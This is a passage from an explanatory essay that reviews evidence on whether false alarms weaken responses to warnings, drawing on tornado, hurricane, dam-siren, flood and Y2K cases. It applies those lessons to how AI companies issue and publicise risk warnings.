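If false alarms weaken the response to warnings, they may do so by reducing trust. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, examined how accurate people thought tornado warnings were, how much they trusted the Weather Service and how they expected to respond to a future warning. False alarms and missed tornadoes were both associated with lower trust, and lower trust was associated with a weaker intention to respond. A forecaster who withholds a warning to protect the service's credibility could therefore damage that credibility if a tornado comes.

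Trainor and colleagues asked about a real event because intentions are easy to state in a survey. In 804 interviews covering 17 weather events, they collected public definitions of a false alarm and asked people whether they had done anything to protect themselves, their family or their property. They then compared the answers about protective action with the official false-alarm ratio for each person's county over roughly the previous three years.

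People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. The odds of acting (the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting) were about 2% lower for each additional percentage point and 18% lower for a difference of ten points. The odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, were 39% lower.

People without a family emergency plan also had 54% lower odds of acting, about the same as the effect of a 38-point difference in the false-alarm ratio. People without children at home were less likely to act too.

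Puzzlingly, people in the study did not seem to know their county's record. Asked how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 64.8% answered 1 or 2, although most of the counties had official false alarm ratios above 50%. After Trainor and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the official ratio did not predict people's ratings, and the ratings did not predict whether they acted.

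In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto could not reproduce the main result. In July and August 2016 they ran four online surveys with 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states, where most American tornado deaths occur. Two of the surveys covered people living in mobile homes, which are especially dangerous in a tornado. The false-alarm ratio in participants' counties averaged about 87% over five years. Neither that ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking action after a past alert.

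A small sample doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Lim and colleagues' figures imply that a false-alarm ratio ten points higher changed the odds of acting by between −3% and +15% in one pair of surveys, and between −6% and +13% in the other. Trainor's 18% reduction is outside both ranges, although its margin of error just about reaches them.

Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more frequent were slightly more likely to have acted. People who thought the alerts were more accurate were also more likely to have acted, though the two opinions seem opposed. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

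When a warning turned out to be false, participants mostly reported relief and gratitude, and they were no angrier than they had been during the warning. After false alarms, 57.9% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38.3% said they would be more likely to second-guess them.

Such answers may overstate how likely people are to heed a tornado warning, since few like to admit that they would ignore one. When asked why they had not acted in the past, 868 participants chose the answer that previous experience had indicated they were not in danger, and 459 said they had not believed the alert was accurate. The first answer could describe a cry-wolf effect, but it could also come from someone who had learned that storms usually pass to the north.

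### Why the studies disagree

The four studies measured both false alarms and the response to them in different ways.

| Study | False alarms | Response | Did more false alarms go with a weaker response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | Yes, judging by casualties |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Trust and intended response | Yes |
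| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported action in a recent event | Yes |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action in a recent event | No |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio | Reported action after a past alert | No |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action after a past alert | No, slightly stronger |

Casualty figures and survey results can differ because they cover different people. Fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, so casualty figures depend heavily on what happened to people in the path of a few violent storms. The surveys mostly cover people who survived an ordinary warning. If false alarms made a small minority stop taking shelter, deaths could rise noticeably while the survey average barely changed.

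The questions about perceived false alarms may not have measured what the researchers wanted. Both teams asked how frequent false alarms were, but the official ratio is the share of warnings that were false. A county in the southeastern surveys received about 13 warnings in five years, or two to three a year. Someone who remembers two false alarms last year could reasonably call them infrequent, even if every warning was false. Lim and colleagues treat their participants' average answer of 39 out of 100 as an estimate of the ratio, and conclude that people think warnings are more accurate than they are. They may be right, but showing it would require asking people more directly what share of warnings were false.

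People also count false alarms differently from the Weather Service. If a tornado hits a farm at the far end of the warned area, the service counts the warning as correct, but a family that sheltered ten miles away may remember a false alarm. In Trainor's interviews, 6.8% of people described a false alarm as a test or malfunction of the warning system, such as a siren set off by accident. People who think of false alarms this way could be tired of them even in a county whose forecasters rarely issue a false warning.

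The measured false alarm ratios for each county are rough estimates. If a county's true ratio is 87% and it receives 12 warnings in five years, chance alone would typically move its measured ratio up or down by about 10 percentage points. The measured ratios in the southeastern surveys typically varied by about 15 points, so much of that variation was probably due to chance, which makes a real effect harder to detect. Trainor's study has the same problem because it used only about three years of warnings per county.

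A more serious weakness of Trainor's study is that everyone in a county shared the same false-alarm ratio, so the result depends on differences among only 17 counties. These ranged from the Bronx to rural Oklahoma, and any other difference between them that affects how people respond to warnings could produce the same pattern. Nearly all the interviews took place after a real tornado, which may have made false alarms less memorable. Trainor and colleagues advise "significant caution" about their result.

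On this evidence, a modest cry-wolf effect is more likely than none. The casualty study found a large effect over 19 years, and two of the three surveys also suggest one. But the largest survey found no effect from the local record of false alarms, and none of the four studies followed the same people through a series of false alarms to see whether they changed.

### What happened when forecasters cut false alarms

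Comparing the same places before and after a change in warnings could separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of other local differences. American forecasters have made two such changes, one of them in October 2007, when they stopped warning whole counties and began outlining only the area in the storm's likely path. Brooks and Correia examined warnings from 1986 to 2016 and found little or no change in detection or lead time as a result.

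The public, however, should have noticed the change, because people at the safe end of a county would no longer have received every warning meant for the other end. Researchers could have tested whether people respond more to the number of false alarms they receive or to the share of warnings that are false. But according to Bewley and colleagues, the Weather Service has no data on how the public responds to its messages. Officials told them that the service lacked the staff and resources to measure this.

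The second change came in 2012, after the disasters in Alabama and Joplin led to calls for fewer false alarms. Forecasters appear to have raised their warning threshold, waiting for stronger evidence before issuing a warning. The figures below, from Brooks and Correia, show how tornado warnings changed.

| Share of tornadoes | 1986 | 2011 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning came before the tornado | 26% | 70% | 50% |
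| Warning came only after it had touched down | 8% | 9% | 14% |
| No warning before or during it | 66% | 21% | 36% |

Between 2011 and 2015, the official false-alarm ratio fell only from 73% to 70%, while the detection rate fell from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The ratio understates the reduction in false alarms, so forecasters got more in exchange for the 17-point loss in detection than the 3-point drop suggests.

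If there were 100 tornadoes and each detected tornado had its own warning, forecasters would detect 75 and give about 203 false alarms with the 2011 figures. With the 2015 figures, they would detect 58 and give about 135 false alarms. That is a third fewer false alarms, or about four fewer for each additional tornado missed. In practice, one warning can cover several tornadoes, but the calculation shows why the number of false alarms can fall much faster than the false alarm ratio.

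Most of the extra misses were weak tornadoes. An emergency manager in Minnesota told the Monitor that the state's small tornadoes mostly hit "cornfields and forests". Bewley and colleagues found that the service has continued to meet its lead-time target for the most damaging tornadoes, which make up about 3% of the total.

The official lead time nearly halved, from 15 minutes to 8, but that figure counts a tornado without a warning as zero minutes. For tornadoes with advance warning, the average lead time fell only from 18.8 minutes in 1986–2011 to 15.6 in 2012–2016. Earlier work by Simmons and Sutter suggests that lead times beyond about 15 minutes do little to reduce deaths, so the failure to warn of some tornadoes probably mattered more than the shorter lead time for the others.

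Brooks and Correia concluded that forecasters' skill had stayed the same and only their threshold for issuing warnings had changed. Two findings support this conclusion. The tornadoes before and after 2012 were similar in strength and duration, and warnings for severe thunderstorms, which nobody had pressed forecasters to issue less often, showed little or no change in performance. But the service also shortened its standard tornado warning from 45 to 30 minutes in 2012, which would have caused some of the fall in detection.

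A few years of death counts cannot show whether the higher threshold saved lives, because fatal tornadoes are too rare and variable. Without data on how the public responded, it is also unknown whether more people took shelter. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and lead times affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in return for better detection, or worse detection in return for fewer false alarms. Lim and colleagues found no clear sign of public complacency, and they advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it.

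Better forecasting can reduce both false alarms and missed tornadoes. In the early 1990s, forecasters got better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones, most likely because of a new network of Doppler radars. From 1986 to the mid-2000s, the share of tornadoes with an advance warning rose from about a quarter to two-thirds without a rise in the false-alarm ratio. The next improvement may come from Warn-on-Forecast, a forecasting system that can give up to two hours' notice. The National Weather Service began using it on a trial basis in 2025, according to the National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026).

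### What carries over to AI warnings

Any system that must either warn or stay silent has to trade misses against false alarms. If an AI company responds to mockery by demanding stronger evidence before it warns, without improving its tests, it will miss more real dangers. The change may look like an improvement at first, because people notice false alarms immediately but may not learn of a miss until something goes wrong. People could see within a few years that the Weather Service was missing more tornadoes because it publishes its misses along with its false alarms. A company that stays silent about a real danger could also lose trust, as the Weather Service seems to when it misses a tornado.

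Tornado warnings also differ from AI risk warnings in that they are frequent and people usually know within an hour whether the danger has passed. That may be why a false alarm brings relief. Anthropic's April warning about Mythos was still open to argument in December, so its audience had no comparable moment when the danger was clearly over. Without one, people may stay worried or gradually decide that the warning was wrong.

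Tornado warnings also come from one official source, so the public can judge a single agency's record. The Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* explains that federal law requires the government to issue storm warnings. AI warnings come from competing companies, their employees, academics and officials, so the tornado studies cannot show whether a false alarm from one company would make people distrust a university researcher or a government tester.

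A family can respond to a tornado warning by going to the basement for half an hour, but an AI warning may require a government to restrict a product or a hospital to replace its software, which takes longer and costs more. The people who must respond are often officials and managers, who can ask for the evidence and may have to justify the expense. Household surveys are weak evidence of how these people would react to repeated false alarms.

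Real tornadoes also remind people why the warnings exist. The United States has about 1,400 tornadoes in an average year, and about a quarter of tornado warnings come true. The worst AI disasters that people warn about have never happened, so an occasional correct warning cannot restore trust. If false alarms do reduce trust, they could therefore reduce it more for AI than for tornadoes, though no study has tested this.

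People are more likely to trust a weather warning that gives a probability, so giving one might help with both tornado and AI warnings. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which probabilities gave people a better understanding of the tornado danger than an outlined area alone. If tornado forecasters gave probabilities, they could use thousands of warnings a year to check whether their 10% warnings came true one time in ten. Someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe has no comparable record.

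## Are false alarms tolerated when taking precautions is expensive?

A family can shelter from a tornado in minutes, but evacuating for a hurricane or a flood can take days. People urged to leave worry about travel costs, dangerous roads and looters, according to Insurance Journal. Evacuating is therefore closer than sheltering to what a company may have to do in response to an AI warning, such as delaying a product it expected to sell.

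People seem to tolerate an occasional false alarm even when precautions are expensive. Most South Carolinians who evacuated for a hurricane that missed them in 1996 apparently left home again for the next one. But some residents of a small town in Washington State stopped evacuating after a faulty siren system gave repeated false alarms. In laboratory experiments, false alarms make people somewhat less willing to pay for precautions. Telling them the probability of the danger helps more than giving slightly fewer false alarms.

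### Two hurricanes that missed South Carolina

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical evacuations of the state's coast for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran. Both seemed to be heading for South Carolina but came ashore in North Carolina. For *Crying Wolf: Repeat Responses to Hurricane Evacuation Orders* (1998), Dow and Cutter interviewed 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach at the entrances of grocery and discount stores less than two weeks after Fran. Of these residents, 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times.

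Judging by these percentages, few people evacuated for Bertha and then stayed home for Fran. If the percentages all describe the same people, 24% changed their decision between the storms, while the share evacuating rose by 18 percentage points. So about 21% must have stayed for Bertha and left for Fran, and only 3% did the reverse. Of every 42 people who left home unnecessarily for Bertha, 39 left again for Fran.

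But Fran was the stronger storm, so more people would probably have left for it anyway. Dow and Cutter had no comparison group that had not gone through the first evacuation, so a cry-wolf effect could have kept some people at home without showing up in the totals.

The residents' own explanations suggest that any such effect was small. When Dow and Cutter asked residents whether they would leave for another hurricane, 21% said no. Only a few of them blamed false alarms, with comments such as "Government leaders cried wolf too often". The largest group thought their homes were safe, or at least safer than anywhere else. Of those who said no, 81% had stayed at home for both storms, so the expense of a wasted trip can't have put them off.

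The survey reflected worse on officials than on evacuation. Only about 6% to 8% of residents named the governor's office as the most reliable source of information, compared with 15% to 18% for the Weather Channel. Nearly half said their next evacuation decision would depend on circumstances, but fewer than 2% of these residents mentioned an order from the governor or local officials. Dow and Cutter believed the unnecessary evacuations had damaged officials' credibility. However, they had not surveyed anyone before Bertha, so residents may already have placed little value on official advice.

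People who distrust the person giving a warning can therefore still respond to the danger if they can check it elsewhere. Coastal residents could watch the storm's track on television. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a government tester such as the AI Security Institute, but only if it has access to the model and publishes its findings.

Research on other hurricanes is mixed. LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites a 1991 analysis by Baker which found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will do so again. It also cites later fieldwork in which false alarms often contributed to decisions to stay. In 2008, about 40% of residents disobeyed mandatory orders to evacuate for Hurricane Ike, although officials had warned of "certain death". Live Science's *Why People Ignore Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* (2008) reported that some people who ignore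 such orders remember earlier evacuations that proved unnecessary, while others have nowhere to go or think they can ride out the storm.

*What predicts hurricane evacuation decisions?* asked people about a hypothetical hurricane. The best predictors of whether they intended to leave were whether they thought they could get hurt at home and whether they thought leaving would make them safer. A false alarm may do little to discourage later evacuations unless it changes one of these beliefs, for example by convincing people that their house can survive any hurricane.

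### When a near miss looks like proof of safety

People who stay home and escape a hurricane may draw that conclusion. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) define a near miss as an event that could well have ended in disaster but by good luck did not. A storm that turns away at the last moment is one example.

Dillon and colleagues ran two studies with members of the public and people who had a specific interest in risk or natural disasters. In the first, participants who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. In the second, participants decided whether to evacuate from a hurricane, and the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. The near miss still had a strong effect, so knowing the odds did not stop people from treating past luck as evidence of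 safety. Expertise did not prevent this either, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

These results come from survey answers, and nobody in the second study actually had to evacuate, but they suggest a different reading of Dow and Cutter's data. The residents who stayed home for both storms had learned nothing about the burden of a needless evacuation. They had, however, twice seen that staying turned out fine, so fewer false alarms might not have changed their minds.

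Near misses can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret them. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* explains how the researchers distinguish a "resilient" near miss, in which good preparation seems to have prevented the accident, from a "vulnerable" one, in which only luck did. People can interpret the same event either way. In a later hurricane experiment, people who learned of a near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who learned of a near miss with obvious harm or of no near miss at all.

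Suppose attackers use an AI model to break into a hospital's network, but a mistake in their own code stops them before they do any damage. The hospital could accurately report that its systems stayed online, which may lead managers to conclude that their defences work, or that the attackers reached the patient records before crashing their own program, which gives managers a reason to spend money. Managers at different hospitals may also have had different near misses. Dillon-Merrill, the lead researcher, has written that nobody yet knows which kind of experience prevails when a group decides together.

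### The sirens below the Tolt dam

Carnation, a town of about 2,200 people in Washington State, lies 14 miles downriver from the Tolt dam, which supplies about 30% of the Seattle area's water. The City of Seattle owns the dam and the evacuation sirens that would warn Carnation if the dam failed.

On 28 July 2020, sirens falsely warned that the Tolt dam had failed. They sounded for 38 minutes because operators could not turn them off, and people trying to escape clogged the roads. The City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025) attributes this and later unplanned soundings to many different faults, including computer problems, water leaking into equipment, a short circuit and human error. By the end of March 2024 there had been eight false alarms in four years, according to the science magazine *Nautilus*.

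Carnation's mayor, Jim Ribail, told the Snoqualmie Valley Record that he went to the town's evacuation hill during three of the false alarms "and no one showed up" (*A Tolt Dam failure is unlikely, but not impossible*, 2025). Collienne Becker, a resident who had expected to die in 2020, told Nautilus that she would now wait to learn whether an alarm was real. But KING 5's *Officials reveal cause of latest Tolt River Dam emergency system false alarm* reports that many residents left their homes during the eighth false alarm. Both accounts could be true, since the mayor was watching one hill and people may have driven elsewhere. Nobody seems to have counted how many people left each time, so it is hard to say how much the response fell.

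Residents who doubted the sirens were likely to be right. The review estimates the chance of the dam failing at 1 in 10,000 a year. There were eight false alarms in four years, or two a year. At that rate, there would be about 20,000 false alarms for every real failure.

Being wrong could still be fatal, but people in Carnation have some time to check. A flood would take at least 90 minutes to arrive, so spending 10 minutes looking for confirmation would use at most a ninth of that time. The review suggests that if the sirens stay, officials could tell people who hear them to check an agreed official source before evacuating. City of Carnation's *Be Dam Ready* gives the opposite advice, "Don't wait - EVACUATE!" Checking first is sensible only if people can get an answer quickly, and in 2020 the town's officials could not find out whether the dam was failing.

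In March 2024 the federal regulator of the dam concluded that the frequent tests and false alarms had "clearly become detrimental instead of beneficial to public safety". Seattle had installed new sirens in 2023, but it turned them off in spring 2024 after they too gave a false alarm, and only turned them back on in November 2025. It now sounds them for testing once a year, during an evacuation drill, instead of every Wednesday at noon. Ribail expects residents to trust the sirens if they prove reliable.

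False alarms did not make everyone in Carnation complacent. The director of the town's senior centre told Nautilus that the experience had left its staff better prepared. In 2018, the authorities took 38 minutes to correct a false missile alert in Hawaii. In a follow-up study, at least one person said they could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be readier for the next alert.

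The governor of South Carolina ordered evacuations because real storms were approaching, whereas the sirens went off because of a leak that had nothing to do with the condition of the dam. An AI company could have the same problem if faulty software repeatedly triggered its automatic misuse alarms. Its staff would have good reason to ignore those alarms, even if they still believed the model was dangerous.

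### A model of trust in flood warnings

Carnation is only one town, and there were no systematic field surveys of cry-wolf effects in floods when Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) built a computer model of these effects in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*. For each year, the model generates a river's highest flow and a forecast probability that the river will overtop its levee. Forecasters issue a warning if this probability reaches the warning threshold.

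How well the community responds depends on its memory of past floods and its trust in the warning system, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

preparedness = ½ × memory + ½ × trust.

Memory rises after a damaging flood and then fades, halving in about 25 years. Trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. Trust doesn't change in a year with neither a warning nor a flood.

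When a flood follows a warning, the community suffers this share of the damage it would otherwise have had:

0.2^preparedness.

A fully prepared community suffers only 20% of the full damage, and a completely unprepared one suffers all of it. If memory is 0.4 and trust is 0.8, preparedness is 0.6 and a flood does 38% of the full damage. After four false alarms, trust falls to 0.4. If memory stays the same, preparedness also falls to 0.4, and the next flood does 53% of the full damage even though forecasters correctly warned of it.

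Sawada and colleagues simulated 1,000 years at a time to find the warning threshold that kept total losses lowest. When they ignored trust and assumed that precautions cost nothing, the best threshold was close to zero, because false alarms did no harm. The best threshold was considerably higher once the model included trust, even though precautions were still free, because false alarms made people trust warnings less and so increased the damage from later floods. Sawada and colleagues call this extra damage the "implicit cost" of a false alarm. Expensive precautions added to the losses from a low threshold.

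The best warning threshold also depends on which mistakes people resent more. When a false alarm reduced trust by 0.8 and a miss by only 0.1, forecasters did best with a higher threshold. Public attitudes affected the best threshold more when forecasts were accurate. When forecasts were poor, forecasters had less room to adjust the threshold, so Sawada and colleagues advise improving accuracy first.

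Trust mattered more in places where high levees made floods rare. People there had little memory of floods to motivate them, and forecasters had few chances to win back trust by being right. No warning of an AI catastrophe has come true, and under the model's standard settings, ten false alarms in a row reduce trust from 1 to 0.

The standard settings are probably too harsh, however. A hit raises trust only as much as a false alarm lowers it, so trust declines whenever more than half of warnings are false. If 75% are false, as with American tornado warnings, each warning lowers trust by 0.05 on average, and about twenty would eliminate it. Yet many people still take shelter from tornadoes. Trust would hold steady at that rate only if a hit raised it three times as much as a false alarm lowered it.

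Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that field data do not fully support their treatment of trust. They assumed a cry-wolf effect, so their model can't show that one exists, but it may help explain why surveys disagree about the effect. Near the best threshold, small changes make little difference to losses. If forecasters across a country already use roughly the right threshold, comparing regions will reveal only a weak effect. Sawada and colleagues recommend tracking how people's responses change after each hit or false alarm, which would be slower and more expensive.

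### Paying to keep roads free of ice

Experimenters can control the number of false alarms directly. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students played the manager of a company that treats a town's roads against ice. Each night they could pay $1,000 in virtual money to salt the roads, or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. They made 60 decisions and could win a little real money. The researchers excluded 34 people, mostly for implausible temperature estimates or for salting every night, leaving 354 in the analysis.

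Most participants received advice from a computer program on whether to salt. The program recommended salting when the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the participant's group. Some participants also saw the probability of freezing. A comparison group saw only the temperature forecast.

LeClerc's dissertation reports the results in detail. The compliance scores below show how closely participants' decisions matched the advice, compared with those of people who had not seen it. A score of 1 means the advice had no effect.

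| Threshold for advising salt | False-alarm ratio | Freezing nights caught, out of 18 | Compliance with advice alone | Compliance with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 18 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 16 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 12 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

People followed the advice less at the highest level of false alarms. Averaged over both kinds of advice, compliance was 1.05 when 68% of recommendations to salt were false alarms and 1.16 when 64% were. LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate and called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" when people ignore weather warnings.

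That 4-point difference in the ratio understates how much the advice changed. The program recommended salting on 56 of 60 nights with the 10% threshold, compared with 45 with the 20% threshold. Nine of the 11 extra recommendations were false alarms. The extra recommendations were also bad advice, because salting cost more than the average penalty for not salting. At a 15% chance of freezing, for example, that penalty is $750, while salting costs $1,000. Participants who ignored some of this advice may have been reacting to its poor quality as well as to the false alarms.

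Reducing the false-alarm rate further, from 64% to 60%, did not make participants who received advice alone more compliant. At 53%, the advice had no measurable effect, perhaps because the program now missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Average trust on a six-point scale still rose, from 2.33 at the highest false-alarm rate to 2.76 at the lowest. The 40% threshold would therefore have looked best in a survey that measured only trust, although its advice was the worst to follow.

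Stating the probability worked better than raising the threshold. At the 20% threshold, stating it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a decision from about $1,050 to $991. That is almost half of the possible reduction, since the best possible decisions would have cost $920. Raising the threshold to 30% without stating the probability cut the cost by only $16, which could easily have been chance.

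Another experiment, by Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, compared false alarms with misses. As Nautilus describes it, participants received forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection. They spent less when the forecasts were prone to false alarms than when the forecasts were more accurate. When the forecasts were prone to misses, they spent more, even in seasons with no warning, because they no longer trusted a forecast of safety. If an AI company misses a danger, its customers could likewise pay for precautions it calls unnecessary.

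### What helps people tolerate false alarms

Explaining a false alarm afterwards probably helps if it gives people a reason to believe the next warning, but an apology can't restore much trust if the warning system stays broken. LeClerc cites research by Cotté, Meyer and Coughlin in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause. Living Snoqualmie's *Seattle Public Utilities issues apology to Carnation residents* reports that the utility, which operates the dam, apologised for the first false alarm and arranged to answer questions at a public meeting within a week. The system gave seven more false alarms after that.

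Officials in the same state had to give another such explanation after tsunami sirens sounded by mistake along Washington's coast on 29 November 2026 and frightened residents evacuated. OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) reports that the state's emergency managers took the blame and promised a review. In *When the Sirens Are Not a Test*, Nutting (2026) called the mistake "a dress rehearsal" and noted that a tsunami from a nearby earthquake could arrive in 10 to 20 minutes. Residents who wait for confirmation, as Becker would in Carnation, might not have time to escape.

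A visible near miss can show people why they were warned, without further explanation. South Carolinians saw Hurricanes Bertha and Fran strike the next state, so they had little reason to think forecasters had invented the danger. This may be why so many evacuated both times. Dillon and colleagues' experiments suggest that a near miss has this effect only if people also see that luck saved them. After an AI near miss, a company should therefore publish what nearly went wrong, even if the details are embarrassing.

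The road-salt experiment supports stating a probability, except when it is low but still high enough to justify the precaution. In earlier versions of the task, salting was worthwhile on average when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%. LeClerc found that participants who saw a probability in this range salted less often than those who saw only the temperature, apparently because a one-in-five chance seemed too small to be worth the expense. Stating a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe could likewise make people trust a warning more but act on it less.

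LeClerc suggested comparing the danger with its usual level. In one experiment, when the chance of extreme cold was 10%, some participants learned that the odds were 3.5 times greater than on a typical winter night. Such comparisons can make people too cautious. They also require a known base rate, which nobody has for an AI catastrophe. A warning about a more familiar harm, such as ransomware attacks on hospitals, could include such a comparison.

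People may also tolerate false alarms better when a precaution protects those who pay for it. A family that evacuates for a hurricane is paying for its own protection. Carnation's residents, however, had to flee from a dam that supplied water to other people. "We get zero benefit from the dam and all the risk", Ribail said. Seattle has agreed to pay the town $500,000, about $230 per resident, and part of the money will fund an evacuation study.

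This is the least certain of the conditions. None of these studies compared people who paid for their own protection with people who paid for someone else's, and Carnation's eight false alarms could also explain its residents' resentment. If who pays does matter, AI companies may quickly lose patience with false alarms, because a company that delays a model loses sales while most of the people it protects are outside the company.

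## How can a prevented disaster be told from one that was never coming?

If an AI company delays a model to prevent an attack and no attack comes, that outcome alone does not show whether the delay prevented an attack or none was ever coming. The best evidence usually comes from people who took no precautions. If they also came to no harm, the danger was probably smaller than the warning implied.

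By this test, the repairs programmers made to computers before 2000 prevented many failures, but probably not an economic collapse. The American flu vaccination campaign of 1976 did not prevent an epidemic, because the flu did not spread among unvaccinated people either. It is still unclear whether the software repairs of 2026 have prevented attacks.

### The paradox and the excuse

A precaution that works can look like a waste of money, an effect called the preparedness paradox. If engineers strengthen a bridge and it survives a flood, drivers may conclude that the flood never threatened it, and object to paying for the next repair.

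Voters seem to give little credit for prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Some voters may have thought the preparation unnecessary, and others may never have noticed it.

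The opposite mistake is crediting a precaution with preventing something that was never going to happen. People can excuse any failed warning by saying that the harm was averted. In January 2000 John Koskinen, who had coordinated the American government's work on the year 2000 problem, said the quiet start to the year showed that the work had succeeded, not that the problem had been minor (*What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). He may have been right, but he could have said the same if the work had been useless.

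The Australian economist Quiggin, who had been a Y2K sceptic, points out in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that it was safe to recommend expensive repairs. People who recommended a full repair programme could take credit if nothing went wrong. Those who recommended waiting for faults to appear would get little thanks for saving money, but a lot of blame if an important system failed.

Unprotected firms matter so much because their outcomes depend on whether the danger is real. Suppose an observer thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, each unprotected firm has a 10% chance of a serious failure, and precautions eliminate that risk. When twenty protected firms come through unharmed, the observer learns nothing, because that would happen either way. If the danger were real, twenty unprotected firms would have only a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of all coming through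 unharmed. If they do, the probability that the danger was real falls from 50% to 0.12 ÷ 1.12, or about 11%.

### What people feared in the year 2000

Many programs stored years as two digits to save space, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. It could then miscalculate a person's age, reject a valid credit card or charge a century of interest. The most frightening possibility was the failure of embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, factory machines and power stations. These chips were hard to find and often impossible to reprogram.

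According to The Irish Times' *Few symptoms of doom but it's too early for the all-clear*, the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni expected a recession on the scale of 1974, and the research firm Giga Information Group thought legal costs could exceed $1 trillion. Archives of IT recounts that Forrester, another research firm, predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations.

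The United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem, including $8.5 billion by the federal government, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion but rest on little evidence.

By late 1999, officials in English-speaking countries were saying that most of the Y2K danger at home had passed, and were warning instead about countries that had done less to prepare. Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Paraguay's Y2K coordinator had predicted so much disruption that the government would have to declare martial law.

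These later warnings are much easier to judge than the earlier ones. Yardeni's recession might have happened if nobody had repaired anything, but there is no way to test that. The warning about Italy was that it would suffer because it had prepared too little, and Italy did enter the new year with less preparation than its critics wanted.

### The faults that programmers found

Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that the danger was real. He had led the year 2000 services of the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche, so he had a professional stake, but many of his examples come from tests that other organisations ran on their own equipment. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have failed to fire. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, they shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried the same with the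 clocks at a car factory, and the security system would not let anyone in or out.

A leap-year software fault at two sister plants provided a natural experiment. On the last day of 1996, control software at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of the year, and the plant shut down, damaging equipment. Its sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but staff there heard about the failure in time to override the system by hand. The first plant's shutdown shows what would have happened at the second without the warning, so the Tasmanian staff averted an accident beyond reasonable doubt.

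Most examples have no such matching case for comparison, and a list of alarming faults does not show how common they were. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and about three of those (4%) would have gone wrong. Kraft considered all its controllers critical because a failure in any of them would have forced it to stop a production line or destroy food. Those few faults could justify searching all 832 devices, but they don't suggest that factories everywhere were about to stop.

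Projected failure rates for embedded chips fell as testing went on. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, the projection was 0.001%, or 10 chips in a million. Some earlier figures may have been high because they counted any device that failed a compliance test. A hospital monitor that prints the wrong year fails such a test, but it can still measure blood pressure.

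### The faults that they missed

Hundreds of faults appeared after midnight on 1 January 2000. Slot machines shut down in Delaware, a video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that appeared to be 100 years overdue, and $50 million in payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme, arrived a day late. The Pentagon lost the ability to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because a repair meant to prevent such failures was itself faulty.

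In the worst case that Thomas describes, a computer system used by nine hospitals in Britain began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome, and some whose pregnancies were at high risk were told they needed no further tests. No one discovered the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

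This counts against waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it, the "fix on failure" strategy that Quiggin favoured for most systems. The strategy works for a slot machine, because everyone can see when it has stopped, but it works badly for software that keeps running and gives plausible wrong answers. Quiggin made an exception for a few critical systems that must never stop, but the hospital system failed without stopping.

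### The countries and firms that did little

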